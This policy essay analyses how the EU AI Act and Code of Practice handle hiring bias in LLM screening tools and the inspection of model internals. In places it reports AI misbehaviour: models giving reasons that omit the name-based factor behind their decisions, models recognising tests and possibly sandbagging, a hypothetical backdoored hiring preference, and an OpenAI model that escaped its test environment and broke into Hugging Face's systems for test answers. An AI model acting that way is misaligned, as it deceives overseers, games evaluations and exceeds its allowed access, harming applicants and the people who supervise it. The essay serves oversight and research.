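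The firm could also rely on the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* expressly includes suppliers of AI models, but it doesn't list what they must hand over. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes that suppliers provide, where available, the results of bias assessments, known gaps in their data and the procedures they used to measure performance. It also suggests that they share relevant logs, because a firm that uses a model through an API typically cannot see the supplier's logs.

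Schnurr identifies a problem with longer supply chains. If the software firm had bought a ready-made assistant from another company that used the laboratory's model, the firm would have no contract with the laboratory, which might not know that anyone was using its model for recruitment. Schnurr recommends passing information along the existing contracts, from the laboratory to the assistant's maker and then to the firm. He would also limit the duty under Article 25(4) to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms.

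The proposal is practical, but the assistant's maker would have to obtain the information from the laboratory under an ordinary contract, and Schnurr accepts that Article 25(4) largely does not cover that step. CERRE, the Brussels think tank that published his paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in narrower duties for suppliers. Schnurr presents the views in the paper as his own.

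An employer that skipped the software firm and pasted CVs into a general chat service could have a clearer claim to help from the service's provider. By changing the service's purpose to recruitment, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1). Article 25(2), which applies from December 2027 like the other high-risk rules, requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one. Under the wording adopted in July 2026, this includes, where relevant, disclosing "known limitations and failure modes" and giving targeted technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn the service into a high-risk system. The employer would then have to meet all of a provider's duties with little help.

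### What the employer can tell the applicant

The employer has Daniel's CV, the job description, the tool's recommendation and the recruiter's notes. It can tell him that the tool recommended rejection and that the recruiter saw no reason to disagree. With the firm's help, it can also rerun the tool on an altered CV and report, for example, that a certificate in cloud computing would have led to an interview.

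The tool may also have written a reason, such as that Daniel's experience is mostly in public-sector networks. The employer might want to copy that sentence into its reply because it is clear, polite and specific to him, but research on hiring by language models gives reason to doubt that it would be true.

### What changes when only the name changes

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether language models treat equally qualified applicants alike. They gave each model the same CV twice, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. The CVs included 111 real ones from information technology. The models were GPT-4o, two versions of Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against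 discrimination.

In simple prompts the instructions worked, and the gaps between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and text from its public careers page. The gap for Mistral Small, one of the open models, grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them for brief reasoning first removed the gaps, but also asking them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought the gaps back. The largest gaps reached 12 points.

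Whenever a significant gap appeared, it favoured black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity statements on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but removing the statements made little difference. They did not identify the cause.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written explanations for references to race or gender, had GPT-4o review them as well, and found none. They then checked 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the name changed, and again found no mention. In one published example, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her long experience in military IT was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. An employer that sent Todd this reason would give him a clear explanation that left out what had changed the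 result.

### What editing the activations achieved

On the four open models, the researchers also edited activations while the models read the CVs. They used a separate set of artificial examples to find directions associated with race and gender, then moved each activation along those directions to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1.

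The models also responded to indirect signals of race in a CV. They favoured applicants in the alumni networks of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Removing names from CVs would not have prevented this bias. Editing reduced the gap, although the directions came from examples that did not involve colleges.

Karvonen and Marks measured the side effects of the editing by giving the models a general-knowledge test and comparing how many candidates each one accepted under realistic prompts.

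| Model | Candidates accepted before editing | After editing | Change in knowledge score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 |

The paper attributes the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but this seems doubtful for the smallest model. Even if that model had gaps of 11 points for both race and gender, and editing had raised everyone to the level of the most favoured group, acceptance would have risen by about 11 points, not 13.5. The edit probably made the model more lenient in general, which an employer would want to know before using it.

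### Whether later studies found the same bias

The closest replication, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models on the same collection of CVs. Another language model suggested traits that might influence decisions and wrote pairs of CVs that differed in one trait. The researchers then measured how often the decision changed and checked whether the reasoning cited the trait. They found gaps of about 3 to 5 points, again in favour of women and of applicants with names associated with black people, which the models' reasoning mostly did not mention. The exception was Grok 4.1 Fast, which speculated about candidates' backgrounds in its reasoning.

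Arcuschin and colleagues did all this without access to any model's internals. Their method also detected 85 per cent of the biases they had told a model to hide. It can miss a bias that the other language model does not suggest, and its pairs sometimes differ in more than the intended trait.

Newer models may be less biased. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured names associated with white people by 2.12 points. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured names associated with black people by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. However, their prompt was short and included no company culture or limit on places. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias under simple prompts, so the software firm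 could not infer from this result how its tool behaves with the employer's instructions.

Bias also appears outside English. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 60 Japanese CVs. On average, the models scored CVs with female names 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with male names. Telling the models to ignore gender had no meaningful effect, while removing the name eliminated nearly all of the difference. But GPT-4o then refused to assess 42 per cent of the CVs because the placeholder for the missing name triggered its safety filter.

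Other results are less consistent. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which covers 18 models and anonymised CVs, reports that asking a model for its reasons tended to increase bias, whereas in Karvonen and Marks's experiments doing so sometimes removed the bias. The type of tool also matters. *Linguistic Triggers* cites a 2024 audit of software that ranks CVs by their similarity to a job description, which favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of comparisons. Daniel's lawyer therefore could not assume from the literature which group this tool favours.

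The evidence that editing works is weaker than the evidence that the bias exists. Karvonen and Marks mention an earlier attempt by other researchers that cut bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompt changed. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested two Qwen models on recommending items such as films. Suppressing the direction for gender cut the internal measure of bias by a factor of three to eight, but made the recommendations more sensitive to demographic details. Anyone who edits a hiring tool therefore needs to test its decisions afterwards, because reducing bias in the activations does not guarantee less biased decisions.

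### Whether explanations for applicants would expose a dangerous model

Daniel's case suggests that a dangerous tendency in the underlying model could go unnoticed even if every employer had to explain its decisions. An explanation of his rejection covers the data in his CV, and screening CVs does not test whether the model withholds knowledge about viruses or would sabotage a safety experiment.

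The claim is more plausible for a tendency that affects hiring itself. If someone had secretly trained the model to favour former employees of one company, each rejected applicant would get a reason that sounded sensible, as Todd Baker did, and the model's own account would probably not mention the company. Changing the former employer on an application and rerunning the tool would expose the preference, but only if someone thought to try it. Thousands of explanations together might show a pattern, but the Act does not require anyone to collect them.

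If the software firm found a pattern, it would have to report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, because the Act's definition of that term includes breaches of fundamental rights obligations. Schnurr notes that Article 73, which creates this duty, does not require suppliers to help investigate, so any duty on the laboratory to help would have to come from Article 25(4). The firm's report would go to a different authority from the one that supervises the model.

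Hiring audits can still provide evidence that is useful for safety. The 63 changed decisions show that Claude 4 Sonnet could write persuasive reasoning that omitted a factor affecting its answer, which matters to any developer that relies on reading a model's chain of thought. But researchers found this by running the same CV twice, and no applicant could have learned it from the explanation of a single decision.

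### Whether findings about internals would help the applicant

If the laboratory found that a direction for gender in its model's activations influences hiring decisions, it would help Daniel most by correcting the model before he applied. The software firm cannot make the correction itself, because editing activations requires access that an API does not provide. Hoffstedde and colleagues point out this limit for models such as Claude and GPT-4o. A firm that built its tool on an open model could make the correction.

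The finding is strong evidence that the tool discriminates against men as a group, but weak evidence that Daniel's name caused his rejection. Suppose the tool interviews 35 per cent of men and would interview 40 per cent of the same men under women's names, a gap at the upper end of those that Arcuschin and colleagues found. Of 1,000 male applicants, it rejects 650. If a woman's name never hurts an application, 50 of those 650 would have been interviewed under a woman's name. The chance that Daniel is one of them is about 8 per cent.

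The employer could find out more by running Daniel's CV again under a woman's name, which requires no access to the model's internals. It should also try other men's names, because a borderline decision can change for trivial reasons. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), most models picked a winner between two equally qualified candidates more than 10 per cent of the time, instead of correctly declaring a tie. If only women's names lead to an interview, Daniel has good evidence that his gender counted against him.

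This result would count as meaningful information under the GDPR if Article 15(1)(h) applies. "The tool would have recommended an interview if you had a woman's name" is short and intelligible, and it concerns the procedure applied to Daniel's data. Once the employer knew this, it would have to include it in its explanation. A statement about a direction in the model's activations would fail the Court's test, because Daniel could not understand it or connect it to his own refusal. It is less clear whether the employer must test how changing the name affects the recommendation. Neither the GDPR nor Article 86 mentions such a test, but an employer that has never checked cannot honestly assure Daniel that only his qualifications counted.

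### Evidence for a regulator or a discrimination claim

A finding about internals is more useful to a regulator, who is concerned with the tool's effect on all applicants. It could indicate, for example, that the model infers race from college names, which a test that changes only first names would miss. Karvonen and Marks also explored whether features inside a model could predict that it would become biased under realistic prompts. They found a suggestive correlation but warned against strong conclusions, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. A regulator could use such a signal to choose which tools to test first, but not to penalise a company.

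Divided supervision makes this difficult. A national authority supervises the recruitment tool, while the AI Office can demand access to the laboratory's model. If the authority suspects that the bias comes from the model, it would need the AI Office's help to examine its activations. The authority can test the tool's decisions without that help, which would be enough for most purposes.

In court, Daniel would rely on EU equality law, which prohibits discrimination in recruitment on grounds including sex and ethnic origin and protects men as well as women. Under the directives on race and sex equality, the burden of proof shifts to the employer once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. Testing the tool the employer used with paired CVs and the employer's own instructions could well establish such facts. Proof that the model represents gender internally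 would not establish them, because a model can recognise that "Daniel" is a man's name without treating him worse for it.

Steering experiments come closer to proving influence. In one on credit decisions, described in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations for black and white applicants, added up to 40 times that difference to the activations, and counted how many decisions changed. An employer could object that it never used the altered model. Tests on the unmodified tool avoid that objection. But *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit that found small biases linked to names in CV-screening models, warns that controlled changes to CVs do not measure the effect on real applicants. It recommends audits with an employer's own applicant data.

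Daniel's main difficulty is getting evidence, because he has no access to the tool. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that a rejected applicant is not entitled to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a court may take into account a refusal to give any information. He could therefore ask the employer whether anyone has tested the tool with different names, and with what results. In the United States, applicants are already suing a software supplier directly. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against black, female and older applicants.

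The employer can prepare for such a question when it buys the tool. It can require the software firm to run paired tests with the employer's own job descriptions and instructions, and to repeat them whenever the laboratory updates the model. The firm can run these tests with only API access, so it does not need the laboratory to disclose anything about the model's internals.

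## Whether the Code moved European policy toward inspecting internals

The Code may have moved European policy toward inspecting model internals, because it lists poor explainability as a source of risk and gives evaluators access to activations. It may instead have changed little, since it relies mostly on behavioural tests of the kind developers already ran. Either reading is compatible with a third, that the Code added a separate set of duties between developers and the AI Office and left individuals' rights unchanged.

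The argument that the Code moved European policy toward inspecting internals depends on four claims: the Code treats opacity as a risk, evaluators who get access to activations will use them, the "state of the art" standard will come to include interpretability as the methods mature, and signatories now do more interpretability work because of the Code. The Code's text can settle only the first claim. The other three depend on how companies and officials act on it.

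### Opacity as a listed risk

Article 55 does not mention explainability, so the Code added something by listing poor explainability among the sources of systemic risk. But it is one of 37 entries, and signatories must consider these when identifying risks but need not do more with them (*Safety & Security Chapter*, online copy published by the Future of Life Institute).

Every signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, a document setting out how it manages systemic risk. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample for a fictional developer that draws mainly on the Code. It suggests how a company might apply the entry on explainability, which appears as "inappropriate model transparency" in a list of things the developer considers when it selects risks.

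Interpretability comes up later in the example, under the risk that a model sabotages its own developer. The fictional company promises to keep the model's chain of thought readable, not to train it to look well-behaved, and to avoid designs in which the model reasons in its activations instead of in words. It promises to develop interpretability methods for monitoring the model only if competition forces it to use such a design.

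METR warns that the example may not fully follow the Code and is not its idea of a perfect framework. The example is still a fair sign of how a careful reader understood the text, since METR sells no models and so has no commercial reason to play down the duty. On this interpretation, developers inspect a model's internals when they can no longer read its reasoning. If developers adopt models that reason without words, interpretability could suddenly become necessary under the Code without any change in policy.

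Some critics thought the Code already took hidden risks too seriously. *EU AI Act* (2025), comments by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, called loss of control as the third draft defined it "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. The company argued that no developer could prove it had taken proper care, because scientists had not agreed on how to measure the risk. It said that large companies, unlike small and open developers, could produce results that looked relevant, and it proposed moving loss of control to the optional list until a later review.

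The first half of this objection is weaker now. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of test answers. OpenAI failed to direct its model for a time, though it did not permanently lose control of it. The second half still has force, because the Code obliges signatories to assess a risk that has no agreed test, and this is the risk for which inspecting a model's internals would help most.

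### Whether evaluators will use the access they get

The Code gives evaluators access to activations where their work requires it, but its other requirements for evaluators make them less likely to use that access. An interpretability researcher would otherwise expect them to use it, since her colleagues inside the laboratories do.

Under the Code's suggested qualifications for evaluation teams, a PhD, a published evaluation method or three years of work is enough if it is relevant to the risk under study. A virologist with no experience of activations could therefore lead an evaluation of biological risk. The Code also requires teams to at least match the efforts of people who might misuse a model when trying to bring out its abilities. A criminal using a chat service cannot edit activations, so a team can match him without editing them. The separate duty to guard against sandbagging is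 a better argument for inspecting internals, but fine-tuning may be enough to meet that duty.

The Code suggests twenty business days for most evaluations. In that time, an outside team has to design and run its tests, fix errors and analyse the results. A team new to the model will probably spend those days on question sets and simulated tasks before it tries to build a probe.

The EU's attempt to test a leading model shows how slow access can be. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes how Anthropic proposed in late May to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use its Mythos model. Negotiations over the type and scope of access then lasted months, and White House restrictions on foreign users complicated them. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency did not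 get access to Mythos 5.1, the latest version, and a person familiar with the matter said that the UK's institute for AI security did not either.

This was a negotiated arrangement with a security agency, so it does not test how the Code works. But it suggests that access to activations, which reveals more about a model than ordinary use does, will be hard to obtain from developers by agreement alone. The Commission no longer depends on agreement. Its regulation on model evaluations, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, obliges the provider to remove technical constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

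Evaluators are more likely to use their access if they work inside the company, with its tools and next to its interpretability staff. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on such "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Either idea would do more for the inspection of internals than the access clause does, but neither has become policy.

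### Whether the methods are too immature to prescribe

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that governments should not yet require companies to examine their models' internals, because the practice was so new that nobody could say what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He argued that this would let companies learn from each other and let outsiders see which of them behaved more responsibly.

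Safety researchers had the same argument among themselves during the drafting. In an online exchange in spring 2025, one regretted that the third draft did not mention interpretability, even where it dealt with explainability. Another, whose organisation supported the Code, replied that the Code prescribes outcomes and names evaluations mainly because the Act does. He thought interpretability techniques were not good enough to be mandatory. The first researcher cited Amodei's essay and accepted that even a duty to disclose would not yet fit a code of this kind, but hoped it soon would.

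Amodei's view deserves some weight because a mandate would probably have favoured his own company, but it is partly out of date. Anthropic's later experiments on suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested give regulators something definite to ask for.

The Code did not take up Amodei's milder proposal either. He wanted companies to disclose their use of interpretability to competitors and the public. Under the Code, companies send the detailed report to the AI Office in confidence, and the published summary need not mention internals. A laboratory that found a good way to detect sandbagging could therefore report it to the AI Office without other laboratories learning of it.

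Supporters of the Code can correctly answer that its "state of the art" standard adapts as techniques improve, but somebody must still decide that interpretability has become part of the state of the art and tell the companies.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter foresaw the problem. In a statement published with the final text in July 2025, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They wanted the AI Office to issue guidance on new developments between reviews. They also warned that nobody at the Office was responsible for following frontier AI research, because its small staff was always working to urgent deadlines, and they proposed a foresight unit to do this.

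The chairs also backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model because it recruited researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government salaries and hiring quickly. The chairs had an interest in seeing their text enforced, but the recommendation is sound for interpretability in particular, because so much of the expertise is inside the laboratories.

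The chairs wrote the chapter assuming it would cover 5 to 15 providers. Soder and Prović (2025) estimated in *From Code to Compliance*, a briefing for the think tank interface, that about 33 models already exceeded the Act's computing threshold in July 2025, and the chairs expected hundreds within a few years. Officials who have to read reports on hundreds of models will have little time to examine the activations of any one of them.

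The Commission has since added expertise. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and that the Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. He works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Verification means proving that a system stays within set limits, which is different from finding out what a large network has learned, though both go beyond testing.

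The guidance so far has concentrated on subjects other than model internals, which is reasonable for a young regulator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report published by the AI Office, covers who may carry out outside tests. A call for tenders on technical assistance included one lot on evaluating AI agents, according to the Commission's help pages for the Act. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a legal analysis with a checklist of who in a company should own, monitor and oversee risk.

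Even familiar tests are hard to supervise. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that the existing rules leave providers considerable discretion in how they evaluate biological risks. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so officials have trouble comparing companies' results. If the AI Office cannot yet compare tests of what models know about viruses, it has little basis for telling a company that its study of a model's activations falls short of the state of the art.

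Providers decide what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena argues more broadly that nobody compels them to disclose that these are choices. This goes too far for signatories, because the Code requires them to record key decisions in their risk assessment and to be able to justify their methods if the AI Office asks. But the duty to justify covers only the methods a company chose, and a company that never considered examining its model's internals has no decision about it to record.

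Her remedy is a public taxonomy that shows such choices without prescribing them. It could record whether each company had looked at model internals and, if not, why not. This would be close to what Amodei proposed, without requiring agreement on a technique.

### What signatories did before the Code

Most leading Western developers signed the Code, though xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused because it feared that the Code would harm AI innovation in Europe, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that followed the drafting. The Code still affects Meta to some extent, since GovAI notes that it also informs how the Commission assesses companies that comply by other means. The AI Office will therefore probably ask Meta how it guards against deception in tests, as it would ask a signatory. But the Code does not require interpretability from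 any company, so the AI Office could not use it to demand interpretability from Meta.

Crediting the Code with a change in practice requires knowing what the signatories would have done without it. Research results led Anthropic's researchers to publish their audit of a model with a hidden objective in March 2025, four months before the final Code. They also led Google DeepMind's team to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, because other methods did better.

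Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which includes experiments on suppressing the model's recognition of tests, appeared two months after the Code. The model kept writing that it was in a test, so Anthropic needed to find out whether its good behaviour depended on recognising tests, and a company in that position would want to check this under any law. This is a simpler explanation for the experiments than the Code's influence, although the timing is consistent with such influence.

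The Code's signatories do not seem to have converged on one approach. Anthropic's published reports describe steering experiments in detail. OpenAI's reported findings about hidden behaviour in GPT-6 Astra came largely from studying its chain of thought, although the company concluded that developers would need to go beyond it. Both companies accepted the same chapter of the Code, and the difference presumably reflects what their researchers are good at. This is weak evidence, since the confidential reports to the AI Office may contain more than either company publishes, but it does not support the view that the Code is driving the work.

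Soder and Prović welcome the Code, but note that its required frameworks mirror the safety policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had already written, with more detail on matters such as risk thresholds. International agreements had converged on the same ideas, and in their view the Code gives those ideas legal weight. It also sets templates and deadlines, and the AI Office can follow up with fines. They think the resulting incident logs and risk assessments could become the first real record of how leading developers govern their models.

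This argument defends the Code well in general, but it is a weak defence of the claim that the Code moved European policy toward inspecting internals. Soder and Prović list the shared ideas as risk management, model evaluations, cybersecurity and outside scrutiny. Interpretability was not among them, so the Code had no established practice of inspecting internals to make binding.

The Code could still protect the practice where it exists. If Anthropic stopped checking whether its models behave worse when they no longer recognise a test, while the models went on recognising tests, the AI Office could cite the duty to minimise deception in evaluations and ask what had replaced the check. Having to justify the change would make it harder for Anthropic to abandon the work, but the duty gives the other signatories little reason to start it.

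### What the AI Office has asked for since August 2026

During the first year of the model rules, the AI Office could not impose fines and worked through conversations with providers. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and said it would, if anything, intensify them once it could enforce the rules. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers found the approach very cooperative.

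The AI Office took the first formal step within a month of the new powers taking effect, when it sent two sets of requests for information. Mätzler dates this to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, says in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty companies received questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

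The companies were wise to treat the requests as compulsory, although the document's title, "Simple request for information", makes this slightly confusing. In the separate procedure for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, a company may ignore a "simple" request. For models, however, the power comes from Article 91, and according to Mondaq, a provider that does not respond or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The German news agency dpa also describes the requests as binding, in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

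The safety requests covered model security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55. The reported subjects did not include inspecting model internals, although a company could mention it when describing its evaluations.

Virkkunen said the models had become so advanced that assessing them was getting harder and harder, which is the difficulty that leads researchers to inspect models' internals. Her remedy was expertise and enough time for outside evaluators, and the Commission sent guidelines on external evaluation with the requests. Better outside testing is useful, but more time does not help much if a model recognises that it is being tested.

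The cyberattacks of summer 2026 gave officials a second opportunity to ask about models' internals. A signatory that reports a serious incident must include a root cause analysis, which under the Code should describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs, and any safeguards that failed. A company can take all of that from its logs. Such a report on the Hugging Face attack would show officials what the agents did and which safeguard failed, but not necessarily whether the model represented its actions as forbidden. Anthropic was able to investigate that question for Mythos 5 by studying its internals. The Code lets each signatory decide whether to do the same.

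If the answers to its requests are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Its July 2026 regulation makes this easier for an office short of specialists, because it lets the Commission appoint members of the scientific panel directly, without a call for applications, and keep a standing list of other experts. Providers can object that an expert is not independent. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

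The Commission is more likely to begin with milder steps than with fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted by Help Net Security, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as happened under the GDPR. An order could matter more for interpretability than a fine. The Commission could, for example, tell a developer to show by some reliable means that its safety test results still hold when the model does not recognise the tests.

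The developments since mid-2025 have different origins:

| Development | Where it comes from | Effect on the inspection of internals |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators can obtain activations if their tests need them | The Code | Allows it |
| The Commission can demand weights and modify a model's state while it runs | Article 92 and the July 2026 regulation | Allows officials to do it |
| Leading developers answer questions on safety and external evaluation | Article 91 | None directly |
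| Anthropic suppresses its models' recognition of tests | The company's own research | Puts it into practice |

European policy has therefore moved toward inspecting internals, but mostly through the Commission's own powers. Those powers come from the Act and apply to Meta as much as to OpenAI. The Code may have helped by naming activations a year earlier as something evaluators could need, but the regulation would have the same force if nobody had signed the Code. So far, the Code has mainly changed companies' documentation and outside testing.

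### Whether individuals lost ground

Some organisations had the opposite complaint, that the Code sacrificed the protection of individuals to focus on large-scale risks. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, objected that the third draft made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination and violations of privacy. It called this "UNACCEPTABLE" and contrary to Article 56(4) of the Act, under which the AI Office must aim for codes that take due account of the interests of everyone concerned, including affected persons.

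The legal argument is weak, because a duty to aim to take due account leaves a lot of discretion. CAIDP has a better one in the Act's definition of systemic risk, which expressly includes effects on fundamental rights. The final Code partly addresses the concern, because its entry on harmful manipulation covers the exploitation of people's protected characteristics, but discrimination itself is still not one of the four specified risks.

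Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, when enforcement began, the Commission said the most advanced developers must address threats to fundamental rights as well as the four risks. A press statement does not change the Code, but the AI Office might question a signatory that had dismissed discrimination without analysis.

Hugging Face pointed to a more practical loss. Under the third draft, developers would share information on certain evaluations and on how they had handled personal data only with the authorities, and no longer with companies that build on the model. This affects individuals indirectly, because an employer or bank that has to explain a refusal would have less information.

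Both complaints compare one draft of the Code with another, and people could not rely on either draft. The Code took away no rights that people had under the law in force, because it interprets Articles 53 and 55 of the Act and cannot amend Article 15 of the GDPR or Article 86 of the Act. The right to an explanation became stronger between the second and third drafts, because the CJEU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The answer about two separate tracks is therefore the most accurate.

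That reply covers legal rights but not the order in which the EU put them into effect. The Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026, but because the EU postponed the high-risk rules, nobody can use Article 86 before December 2027. Although the Code did not cause that delay, the safety track will still have taken effect first for someone whom an automated system refuses a job in 2027.

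The two tracks also have different complainants. The AI Office opened a complaints tool for individuals and organisations, but Help Net Security notes that it excludes model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build on a model can complain about those duties through a separate channel. Employees and contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, much as the Code's chairs had recommended. An applicant who suspects that the model behind a recruitment tool is biased can complain about the tool. To raise the model itself through these channels, she would need the software firm to complain or an employee or contractor of the laboratory to report it.
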